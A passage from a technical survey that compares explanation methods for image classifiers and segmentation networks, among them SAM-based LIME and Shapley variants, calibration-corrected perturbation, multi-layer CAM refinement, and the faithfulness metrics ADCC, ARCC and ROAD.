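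They tested the method on 100 images with EfficientNetB4, a photograph classifier, using 256 altered pictures per explanation. They tuned four superpixel algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, which produced 21 on average. Each explanation contained up to three segments that scored well above the average.

For the deletion check, Knab and colleagues hid the explanation and counted the images whose predicted class changed. For the preservation check, they hid everything else and counted the images that kept their class. Incremental deletion removes segments from the most to the least important until the class changes, and measures the area under the classifier's confidence, so lower is better. These are the results with plain LIME:

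| Test | DSEG-LIME | SLIC | Watershed | Felzenszwalb | Quickshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion check | 72 | 39 | 44 | 43 | 33 |
| Preservation check | 77 | 74 | 79 | 71 | 68 |
| Incremental deletion | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| Compactness (lower means smaller) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

DSEG-LIME scored far better than the other methods on the deletion check, slightly worse than Watershed on preservation, and clearly worse than both SLIC and Watershed on incremental deletion. With three later variants of LIME, however, DSEG-LIME's incremental deletion score was between 0.44 and 0.50, better than that of any superpixel algorithm.

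The limit of three segments favours a method that puts a whole object into one segment. If SAM outlines an entire elephant, hiding the explanation removes the elephant, and almost any classifier will change its prediction. If SLIC cuts the same elephant into eight segments, hiding three leaves five visible. DSEG-LIME's explanations were also somewhat larger on average.

The second level of the tree helps separate these two causes. When Knab and colleagues split the top segments into parts, the deletion result fell from 72 to 45, not far above SLIC's 39, and preservation fell to 63, well below SLIC's 74. Compactness hardly changed, from 0.17 to 0.16. The advantage on the deletion check therefore seems to come more from keeping the object whole than from covering a larger area. The advantage also varies between classifiers. On ConvNext, a newer convolutional network, DSEG-LIME led SLIC on the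 deletion check by only 67 to 64.

Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people to rate the explanations for 20 of the images from 1 to 5, based on which ones "best explain the concept" that the classifier had predicted. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16, and Felzenszwalb's algorithm came next with 3.25. A person can give the highest rating to the cleanest cut-out of an airliner without considering what the classifier relied on, so the ratings measure plausibility.

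In one example, EfficientNetB4 labels a cross between a horse and a zebra as "zebra". The first level of DSEG-LIME highlights the whole animal, and the second highlights areas with zebra-like patterns, which is much more informative. SAM can fail to find usable segments. It treated a picture of a hermit crab on sand as a single segment, which left LIME with nothing to compare, while LIME still produced an explanation with SLIC segments.

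### A cheap stand-in for the classifier

Shapley values need many more runs of the classifier than LIME's 256. In 2023, Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Explain Any Concept*, proposed computing them over SAM segments with a surrogate, a small model that imitates the classifier on one picture only. They run the real classifier on a sample of masked versions of the picture. The surrogate then learns to predict the classifier's output from the list $b$ of visible segments:

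$$f'(b) = f_{\text{fc}}\big(h(b)\big)$$

The trainable part, $h$, is a single linear layer that turns the list into a feature vector like the one the classifier computes just before its last layer. The other part, $f_{\text{fc}}$, is the classifier's own last layer, which stays fixed. The researchers then compute the Shapley values from the surrogate, which is fast enough for 50,000 samples.

Sun and colleagues argue that LIME's linear model is too simple and that reusing the last layer makes their surrogate more accurate. But the last layer of ResNet-50, the network they mainly tested, is also linear apart from the softmax. The surrogate therefore amounts to

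$$f'(b) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(Hb + a) + d\big)$$

with $H$ and $a$ learned and $W$ and $d$ copied from the classifier. Each segment adds a fixed amount to each class score, whatever else is visible. The softmax bends the resulting probabilities, but otherwise the surrogate has no way to represent grass that counts only when the elephant's body is visible. The more a classifier combines evidence from different segments in its earlier layers, the less accurate these Shapley values will be.

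The method (EAC) still did well on masking tests. On ImageNet photographs, it had an insertion score of 83.4, followed by LIME with 76.6. On deletion, where lower is better, EAC scored 23.8 and the next-best method scored 25.3. The competing methods differed from EAC in both how they explained the model and which image regions they used, since they worked with superpixels or individual pixels instead of SAM segments.

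A further test changed only the surrogate. Insertion was 81.8 when the surrogate used the classifier's last layer, 78.1 with an ordinary linear surrogate, and 50.4 when the surrogate had to learn its last layer too. Sun and colleagues did not report a score for Shapley values computed with the classifier itself, because one image took more than 24 hours. Their results therefore show that the surrogate ranks segments usefully, but not how close its values are to the exact Shapley values. They could have checked this on simple pictures, since ten segments have only 1,024 combinations.

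Later researchers tried to improve the surrogate or do without it. Zaval and Ozer (2024), in *Improving the Explain-Any-Concept by Introducing Nonlinearity to the Trainable Surrogate Model*, added a second trainable layer with a nonlinear function before it, so that the surrogate could represent combinations of segments. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the insertion score rose from 84.0 to 85.6 with tanh but fell to 83.6 with sigmoid. Either combinations matter little on this test, or the larger surrogate doesn't learn them well from the sampled pictures.

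Hasić, in *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, describes a 2025 successor called Any Segment Explanation, which uses no surrogate. It adds the effect of inserting a segment into a blank picture to the effect of deleting it from the full one:

$$s_i = \big[u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)\big] + \big[u(N) - u(N\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all segments. The method took about 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 60 for EAC. Hasić's claim that it ignores how segments depend on each other is only partly true. In the elephant example, the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, exactly twice the Shapley values. This relationship holds whenever segments interact only in pairs, but not when an effect needs three or more segments.

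Any Segment Explanation beat EAC in seven of eight comparisons over four networks. On ResNet-50, its insertion score was 91.1, against 83.4 for EAC. It lost only on deletion with MobileNet-v2, where it scored 6.6 against EAC's 6.0 (lower is better). Part of its lead may come from ranking segments by the effects of inserting and deleting them, which is much the same thing the tests measure. It also draws its segments from both SAM and SAM 2, so it has more to choose from than EAC.

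Hasić's next method, CorrSHAP, considers combinations again, but only among segments whose pixels are strongly correlated. With ResNet-50 it took 0.46 seconds per image, compared with 25 seconds for ordinary sampled Shapley values, and the insertion scores were almost the same (82.6 and 82.3). The shortcut assumes that a classifier combines segments that look alike. CorrSHAP could miss the interaction between grey skin and green grass in the elephant example, because they look very different.

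### How much the choice of segments matters

Most of these comparisons set one complete method against another, so the cause of a better score is hard to identify. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split the methods into components and recombined them into more than 300 pipelines, with different ways of segmenting the image, choosing what to hide, and turning the outputs into scores. They ran each pipeline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which took close to a billion classifier runs.

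They judged the results by Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), a measure from Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. It hides a growing share of the image twice, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. Let $L_k$ and $M_k$ be the pixels hidden at step $k$ in each case. Over ten steps, from nothing hidden to everything hidden,

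$$\text{SRG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\Big[p_c(x \text{ without } L_k) - p_c(x \text{ without } M_k)\Big]$$

SRG is essentially the insertion score minus the deletion score. Either score alone can rank methods differently when the tester changes how hidden pixels are filled. Blücher and colleagues found that combining the two gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling them.

Pihlgren and Främling compared a plain 7 by 7 grid with SLIC set to produce 49 segments. They also tried smoothing, in which the hidden areas fade out towards their edges and each pixel's score blends the scores of nearby segments. The table shows SRG in percent, averaged over the other choices. PDA scores a segment by how much the output falls on average when the segment is hidden, and RISE by the average output when the segment is visible.

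| Segments | Smoothed scores | PDA | LIME | Kernel SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | No | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC | No | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Grid | Yes | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Yes | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Without smoothing, replacing the grid with SLIC raises the score by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the best and worst formulas in the table differ by at most 1.2. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula, which most papers present as their contribution, has little impact. With smoothing, however, SLIC adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as changing the formula. Pihlgren and Främling tested only the grid and SLIC, not segments from SAM.

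The number and choice of altered pictures mattered even more. With random hiding, LIME averaged 6.8 on 50 pictures, 24.1 on 400, and 25.8 on 4,000 or more. The formula also mattered with 50 pictures, since RISE scored 16.0 on the same ones. LIME estimates up to 49 coefficients and a constant from those 50 pictures, so it has almost no extra pictures to average out errors. If a comparison gives one method more samples than another, the difference in their scores may therefore have little to do with their formulas.

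Hasić's results give some independent evidence that segmentation matters. On ResNet-18, replacing SLIC with Quickshift raised CorrSHAP's insertion score from 54.7 to 60.2, whereas replacing CorrSHAP with sampled Shapley values changed the score by no more than 1.4 points. But on ResNet-50's deletion test, the calculation made more difference than the segments.

Two methods can also give very different explanations when both start from SAM. Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with EAC on 50 images using ResNet. Hiding EAC's explanation changed the predicted class for 38 images, while hiding DSEG-LIME's changed it for 27. EAC's explanations were also less than half as large on the compactness measure. EAC took 327 seconds per image and DSEG-LIME took 8, so EAC's extra sampling may account for much of the difference.

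### When the model's units cut across objects

Hiding a whole segment does not reveal which part of it had the effect. For the imagined classifier that relies on the spots on a leopard's flank, more sampling makes the whole animal's score more precise but does not trace the effect to the flank. Smaller segments could separate the flank from the rest of the animal, but then the person choosing the segments would have decided how specific the answer could be.

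Smaller segments don't help if the classifier uses something that lies across a border. Suppose a network recognises elephants only by the curve where the back meets the sky. It gives a probability of 0.8 when the elephant and the sky are both visible and 0 otherwise, because hiding either one removes the curve. The Shapley values are then 0.4 for each. The network uses only the curve, but a person who saw these values would probably conclude that it uses the animal and its surroundings.

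*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a fixed list of human-labelled concepts may bias an explanation and miss important parts of the model's computation. SAM needs no such list, but its segments also reflect how people divide up a scene.

One response is to let the network decide which segments belong together. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, use SAM to segment 400 photographs of each class, then group the segments by the features that ResNet-50 computes for them. If the network represents wheels in different photographs similarly, they form one concept. Their method, HU-MCD, finds the main directions in feature space for each group. It can then split an image's feature vector $\phi$ into a part $\phi_j$ for each concept and a remainder $\phi_\perp$.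 Because the network's last layer is linear, the class score splits in the same way (leaving out a constant):

$$w^\top\phi = \sum_j w^\top\phi_j + w^\top\phi_\perp$$

The last term measures how much of the score the concepts leave unexplained, which LIME and EAC don't report. For the class "tailed frog", one of the concepts was human hands, a possible shortcut whose contribution the method can estimate.

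Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to choose which of five concepts matched a highlighted region. They chose correctly 70 percent of the time with HU-MCD, 43 percent with ACE, an older method based on superpixels, and 31 percent with MCD, which groups cells of the network's feature grid instead of segments. When the researchers deleted or inserted concepts in order of importance, HU-MCD did about as well as MCD or better. In this experiment, using units that people recognise more easily did not make the explanation less faithful.

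The candidates still come from SAM, so the curve along an elephant's back could never become a separate concept. Grobrügge and colleagues also acknowledge that the segments the network treats as similar may differ from those that people consider similar.

A more radical solution is to build the classifier from segments. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a model that receives SAM segments, scores each segment for each class, and combines the scores using learned weights. The explanation comes from the same sum that produces the prediction, so the segments are the model's units at that stage. This approach can't explain an existing classifier, and the sum doesn't show how the model arrives at each segment's score.

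### Unnatural pictures and recalibration

All of these methods run the classifier on images with missing pieces, unlike the photographs it was trained on. HU-MCD reduces this problem by carrying the mask through the network along with the image. After the first layer, it ignores values that depend only on hidden pixels, so the network has no large grey patch to react to. The method works only for convolutional networks and requires access to their internals.

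In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) correct the classifier's confidence instead. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are right. They found that common image classifiers lose their calibration on masked pictures, so a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6 may reflect miscalibration rather than lost evidence.

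They prove how this affects the apparent value of a set $S$ of features. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in the classifier's average loss when it can see $S$ instead of a completely hidden input, let $f_S$ be its output when it sees only $S$, and let $Y$ be the true label. Then

$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\varnothing) + I(f_S, Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the output for a fully hidden input is from the real class frequencies. The second is the information the output carries about the true label, and the third is the calibration error. A set of features can therefore seem less useful than it is if the classifier is poorly calibrated when the other features are hidden.

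Their method, ReCalX, divides the class scores $z_k$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If two classes score 2 and 0, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 0.88 at $T=1$ and 0.73 at $T=2$. Ordinary temperature scaling fits one value of $T$ on complete images. ReCalX sorts masked images into ten groups by how much of the image is hidden, and fits a separate value of $T$ for each group. It uses 200 labelled images, with ten masked copies of each per group.

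On ResNet-50 with hidden areas set to zero, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error across masking levels from 0.418 to 0.013, while ordinary temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.181. For a vision transformer, temperature scaling raised the error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.008.

Better probabilities don't guarantee a better explanation of one picture. Decker and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference between an explanation and the one that a perfectly calibrated model would give is at most

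$$2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

For 95 percent certainty, the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference can never exceed 4. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound at that level of certainty, and evidence for ReCalX on individual images has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, explanations became more stable. When Decker and colleagues changed 200 ImageNet photographs very slightly, the average change in LIME's scores for DenseNet121, another image classifier, fell from 1.17 to 0.95, and the change in Kernel SHAP's scores fell from 1.47 to 1.13. Stability is useful but not enough, because a heatmap that was the same for every picture would also be perfectly stable.

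Their evidence for faithfulness comes from tabular data, where they removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the model. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33 percent with ReCalX's ranking and 24 percent with the original ranking. For images, they show examples in which the recalibrated scores concentrate more on the object. An earlier version, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), also relied on agreement with people and on locating objects, which are closer to measures of plausibility than of faithfulness.

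Recalibration also leaves the classifier's output for a strange picture largely unchanged. If the classifier mislabels an oval patch as a balloon, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example, ReCalX can lower the probability of "balloon", but "balloon" will still rank first, because dividing all the class scores by the same temperature doesn't change their order.

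## Adding evidence from other layers and from masking

A refinement can also correct an existing heatmap with more evidence from the model, as two methods from 2026 do. RefineCAM multiplies maps from several layers of an image classifier. Dual-Evidence Attribution combines gradients with the results of masking, and it explains networks that outline objects instead of naming them. Both methods add information about the model that the first heatmap lacked. But the scores their developers use partly reward the way each method builds its maps, so it is hard to tell how much more faithful the maps become.

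### Multiplying maps from several layers

Earlier layers have finer grids than the last one, which Grad-CAM normally uses, but their maps are noisier. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes this to "shattered gradients", meaning that gradients in a deep network can vary so erratically that they resemble noise.

*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) gets usable maps from these earlier layers by weighting each cell of a channel by its own gradient, whereas Grad-CAM gives every cell in a channel the same weight. It then merges the maps from several layers, from coarse to fine.

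RefineCAM, from Domeniconi and colleagues, merges maps by multiplying them, and it works with any method of the Grad-CAM family. It starts from a chosen layer $l$ and computes a heatmap $L^c_{l'}$ for class $c$ at that layer and at selected deeper ones. It enlarges all the maps to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$L^c_{l,\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}$$

Finally, it rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Four invented pixels from a photograph of a bird show the effect with three layers:

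| Pixel | Shallow | Middle | Deep | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's eye | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Twig beside the bird | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Plain feathers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Leaf in the corner | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leaf has the highest score in the shallow map but disappears from the product because its score in the deep map is zero. Domeniconi and colleagues compare the multiplication to a logical "and", since a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every layer's map.

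A single layer can therefore erase a pixel. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM can't recover an important region that the original maps leave out. If the classifier had used the leaf to recognise the bird and the deep map had left the leaf out, the refined map would show a crisp bird and no leaf.

Inside the area that the deep layers mark, the fine detail comes mainly from the shallow map. Guided Grad-CAM similarly gets its detail from guided backpropagation, and most of that detail turned out to reflect the photograph. The same could be true of RefineCAM, because shallow channels respond to edges in almost any network. The test with randomised weights would help settle this, but Domeniconi and colleagues don't report it.

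### Trivial maps that earn high scores

Domeniconi and colleagues judge their refined maps with a new score, ARCC, because worthless maps can do well on older ones. One popular older score is the average drop. It multiplies the image $x$ by the heatmap $L$, which darkens the low-scoring areas, and measures how much confidence the classifier loses:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p_c(x) - p_c(x \odot L)\big)}{p_c(x)}$$

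A small drop in confidence is supposed to mean that the heatmap kept everything the classifier needs, but a heatmap can achieve this by keeping nearly the whole image. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with "Fake-CAM", which gives every pixel a score of 1 except for one corner pixel, which gets 0. On the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, its average drop with ResNet-50 was 0.38 percent, compared with 8.61 percent for ScoreCAM, the best real method, and 32.99 percent for Grad-CAM.

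Fake-CAM can also do well on the insertion test. On VGG-16 it scored 35.7, compared with 19.6 for Grad-CAM. The deletion test, where lower scores are better, revealed its weakness, with Fake-CAM scoring 32.9 and Grad-CAM 11.1.

Poppi and colleagues added two more measurements to the average drop. Complexity is the average value of the heatmap, so a map that highlights less of the image has a lower complexity. Coherency checks whether a method repeats itself. It computes a second heatmap from the darkened image and correlates it with the first:

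$$\text{Coherency} = \text{corr}\big(L(x \odot L(x)),\; L(x)\big)$$

They rescale the correlation to lie between 0 and 1. ADCC is then the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{AD}}}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is low. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero, while Grad-CAM scores 0.75 on ResNet-50. Researchers still used ADCC in 2025. *JAFAR* applies it to Grad-CAM maps made from enlarged feature grids. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* introduces a Grad-CAM variant called ShapleyCAM. It also uses ADCC but calls for better measures.

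Domeniconi and colleagues found a trivial map that scores well on ADCC too. Their "HalfCAM" sets every pixel to 0.5 except one set to 0 and one set to 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map only halves its brightness, and a classifier can usually still recognise it. The map is the same every time, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. If the classifier loses no confidence, ADCC is $3/(1+2+1) = 0.75$, the same as Grad-CAM's score.

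ARCC keeps coherency and complexity but replaces the average drop with a masking test called ROAD:

$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

Like Symmetric Relevance Gain, ROAD compares hiding the least important pixels first with hiding the most important first. Domeniconi and colleagues average the difference in the classifier's probability between the two orders with 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the pixels hidden. Almost all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied, so the order in which they are hidden doesn't depend on the model. Neither order should reduce the probability more on average, so ROAD should be near zero, which also lowers ARCC. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM, a map like Fake-CAM and a map of random values all scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

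### How ROAD fills the hidden pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues designed ROAD (*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, 2022) after finding a flaw in tests that remove pixels and train a new network on what remains. The new network can learn from the shape of the holes. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good heatmap leads the tester to remove the object. The hole shows which side the object was on, so the new network can still answer correctly, and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

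They express this with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the shape of the holes, and $x'$ the picture after the holes have been filled. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the holes. The third offsets the second, but it disappears if the holes have an obvious fill colour, because their shape is then visible in the picture.

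The leak is large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the hole patterns alone, as black-and-white images, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the holes came from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full photographs. The leak could be especially serious for refinements that follow an object's outline, since removing a segment that matches an elephant's outline leaves a hole in the shape of the animal.

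ROAD therefore makes the holes hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It also adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the regular pattern.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant colour and retrained the model, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. The smoother filling raised this correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 in one removal order and 0.94 in the other. Skipping retraining cut the time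 for one method from over an hour to 33 seconds.

A large hole still turns into a smooth patch that few real photographs contain. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, fill holes with a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content, and find that this significantly changes the evaluation results for heatmap methods. A method's ROAD score therefore still depends partly on how the tester fills the holes.

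### Test images with known relevant pixels

To find out which score to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues built a set of images in which they knew which pixels were relevant. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, rotation and position, and some are very small. All six kinds of shape have the same mix of backgrounds, so the background doesn't help predict the class. All four networks reached about 99 percent accuracy, so they must have used the shapes.

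This makes heat on a distant part of the background a clear error. It is less clear which pixels of a shape the network uses. It might recognise a square by one corner, while the reference map marks the whole square. It also has to use the pixels inside an outline to tell an empty circle from a filled one, even though the inside of an empty circle is only background.

Domeniconi and colleagues computed heatmaps with ten methods, including Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME, and compared them with the reference maps using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. Of the scores they tested, ARCC predicted this similarity best and the average drop predicted it worst.

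They repeated the check on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created to test explanations by removing parts of the birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program that draws the birds can draw the same bird without its beak, whereas ordinary masking tests would cover the beak with a grey patch. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so such birds aren't new to the network.

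Hesse and colleagues get the known answer from the network itself. They remove one part of the bird at a time and record how much the network's score for the species falls. They then add up the heat on each part and check whether the heatmap ranks the parts in the same order. If the network doesn't use the feet, the heatmap shouldn't highlight them, even though they belong to the bird. They acknowledge that this test treats each part separately, whereas a real network may combine them.

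Their overall score also measures whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the bird, and whether the heatmap changes correctly when it explains a different species. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, possibly because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that heatmaps can find important areas without measuring their importance reliably, or that a heatmap may be too crude a description of the model.

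On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD predicted the overall score about equally well, so ARCC's advantage appeared only on the images of shapes, where compact maps score higher against the reference. If a shape covers $s$ pixels and a heatmap spreads evenly over $a$ pixels that include all of it, their cosine similarity is $\sqrt{s/a}$, so a map four times the size of the shape scores 0.5. For small shapes on large backgrounds, a score that penalises large maps will probably agree with this reference more often than one that depends only on the order of the pixels.

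### RefineCAM's results on photographs

Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the average ARCC scores before and after refinement, where higher is better:

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
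| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

The score rises in 13 of the 20 cases, though two of those gains are only 0.01. Domeniconi and colleagues overstate these results in their abstract, where they write that RefineCAM "consistently outperforms existing methods". Guided Grad-CAM scores lower with refinement on all four networks, as do four of the five methods on Swin-Tiny. On VGG11, DeepLIFT without refinement had the best score, 0.54.

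Swin-Tiny is a transformer, a type of network that repeatedly mixes information between different parts of the image. Its layers may therefore mark different places for the same evidence, and multiplying their maps would erase any place that they don't all mark. Guided Grad-CAM probably fails because each of its maps already contains the guided backpropagation map as a factor. Multiplying $N$ of them raises that factor to the $N$th power, which leaves only a few bright dots.

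The "before" scores come from the noisy maps of the shallowest layer tested. Domeniconi and colleagues don't report scores for maps from the last layer, the usual choice. The improvement from 0.37 to 0.51 shows that adding deeper layers helps a shallow map, but the deep map alone might have done as well.

ARCC also seems to favour multiplication, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 darkens most of a map and so lowers its complexity. Domeniconi and colleagues tried replacing the product of the $N$ maps with its $N$th root, the geometric mean. Taking a root doesn't change how the pixels rank, so both versions must have the same ROAD score. But ARCC was higher for the plain product with Grad-CAM++ (0.63 against 0.57), LayerCAM (0.74 against 0.70), ScoreCAM (0.70 against 0.64) and ShapleyCAM (0.32 against 0.31). It was higher for the geometric mean only with Guided Grad-CAM (0.15 against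 0.12).

These differences can come only from complexity and coherency. For the four bird pixels, the rescaled scores average 0.37 with the product and 0.56 with the geometric mean. If ROAD is 0.5 and coherency is 0.9 in both cases, ARCC is 0.64 for the product and 0.56 for the geometric mean. The product scores higher although it contains no extra evidence about which pixels matter more.

Domeniconi and colleagues attribute the product's success to better noise filtering. They also see ARCC's sensitivity to the size of the scores as a strength. In their example, taking the eighth root of every value in a Grad-CAM++ map spreads the heat more widely and lowers ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63, while ROAD stays at 0.71. This is reasonable if the aim is to penalise maps that highlight almost everything. But raising a finished map to a higher power would make it more compact without using any more information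 from the model, and could raise ARCC. A fair control would compare RefineCAM with a shallow map multiplied by itself the same number of times. Reporting ROAD separately would also show how much of each gain comes from ranking the pixels better.

The most direct test would have been to score the refined maps against the known pixels of the shapes. Domeniconi and colleagues used the shape images only to choose among the scores, then judged RefineCAM by ARCC on photographs. This evidence is indirect because ARCC agreed with the known pixels for unrefined maps, but might not for maps that a method has made more compact.

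### Explaining a network that outlines objects

Dual-Evidence Attribution explains semantic segmentation networks, which give every pixel a probability for each class, such as "bird" or "background". The segmentation is the model's own output, and the user wants to know why the network labelled a particular region as "bird". With a classifier, segmentation is an outside tool that helps present the explanation.

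The explanation therefore needs a single number for a region. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, use the average probability of class $c$ over the pixels $u$ of a mask $M$:

$$s_c(x,M) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{u \in M} p_c(x)_u$$

Seg-Grad-CAM, which directly extends Grad-CAM, averages the gradients of a region's score over each channel. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, point out that this discards the region's location. Suppose a channel has a value of 1 at each of two birds, and the user asks only about the one on the right. If the gradient is 0 at the left bird and 0.4 at the right, averaging over these two cells gives the whole channel a weight of 0.2, so the map highlights both birds equally.

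Hasany and colleagues instead multiply each cell's response $A^k$ by its own gradient, as LayerCAM does in a similar way for classifiers. In its finest version, their map is

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big)$$

where $s$ is the region's score. The left bird now gets 0 and the right one 0.4. They judged the results mainly by eye and by their resemblance to maps from RISE. They also warn that their maps can be too fine, leaving out context that the network needs to label the region.

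### When gradients and masking disagree

Dual-Evidence Attribution starts with this cell-by-cell gradient map, $A_g$. It also makes a masking map, $A_r$, by hiding the squares of a fixed grid and recording how far the region's score falls each time. After scaling both maps to run from 0 to 1, it combines them:

$$A_f = \alpha A_g \odot (1 + \beta A_r) + (1-\alpha)A_r$$

Sakib and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0.35$. These invented pixels show what happens when the two kinds of evidence agree and when they don't:

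| Evidence | Gradient | Masking | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in both | 1 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Only the gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Moderate in both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Only masking | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

Masking can reveal evidence that the gradient misses because of saturation, such as a bird's beak that has already raised the probability close to its maximum. RefineCAM would erase the beak if any of the layers it uses gave the beak a value of zero. Dual-Evidence Attribution restores the beak because the last term of the formula doesn't depend on the gradient.

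Gradients can be large where masking has no effect, for example along an edge in the background that the network hardly uses. Sakib and colleagues describe the multiplication as a gate that weakens pixels with only one kind of support. But the rest of the formula is a weighted average that favors the gradient, even where masking has no effect. It gives such an edge 0.65, more than a pixel with moderate support from both sources.

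Masking can also mislead. If a car has two visible wheels and the network needs only one, hiding either wheel alone may change nothing, although the network responds to both. The gradient may then be the better evidence, and the formula preserves it. However, the formula cannot distinguish a redundant wheel from an edge that doesn't matter, because both have a high gradient and no masking effect.

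### A benchmark for segmentation networks

Sakib and colleagues tested the method on photographs from Pascal VOC and SBD, a related collection, using three segmentation networks: DeepLabV3, FCN and the smaller LRASPP. In each image they explained the most common type of object, using its hand-drawn outline as the mask $M$. They compared Seg-Grad-CAM, the cell-by-cell gradient map, the masking map and the combination.

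To measure faithfulness, they hid the highest-scoring 20 percent of pixels inside the mask and recorded the relative fall in the region's score. The gradient map produced a fall of 22 percent on SBD and 29 percent on Pascal VOC. The combined map beat the gradient map in all 17 runs and Seg-Grad-CAM in all 15 runs that included it, but the masking map alone did best.

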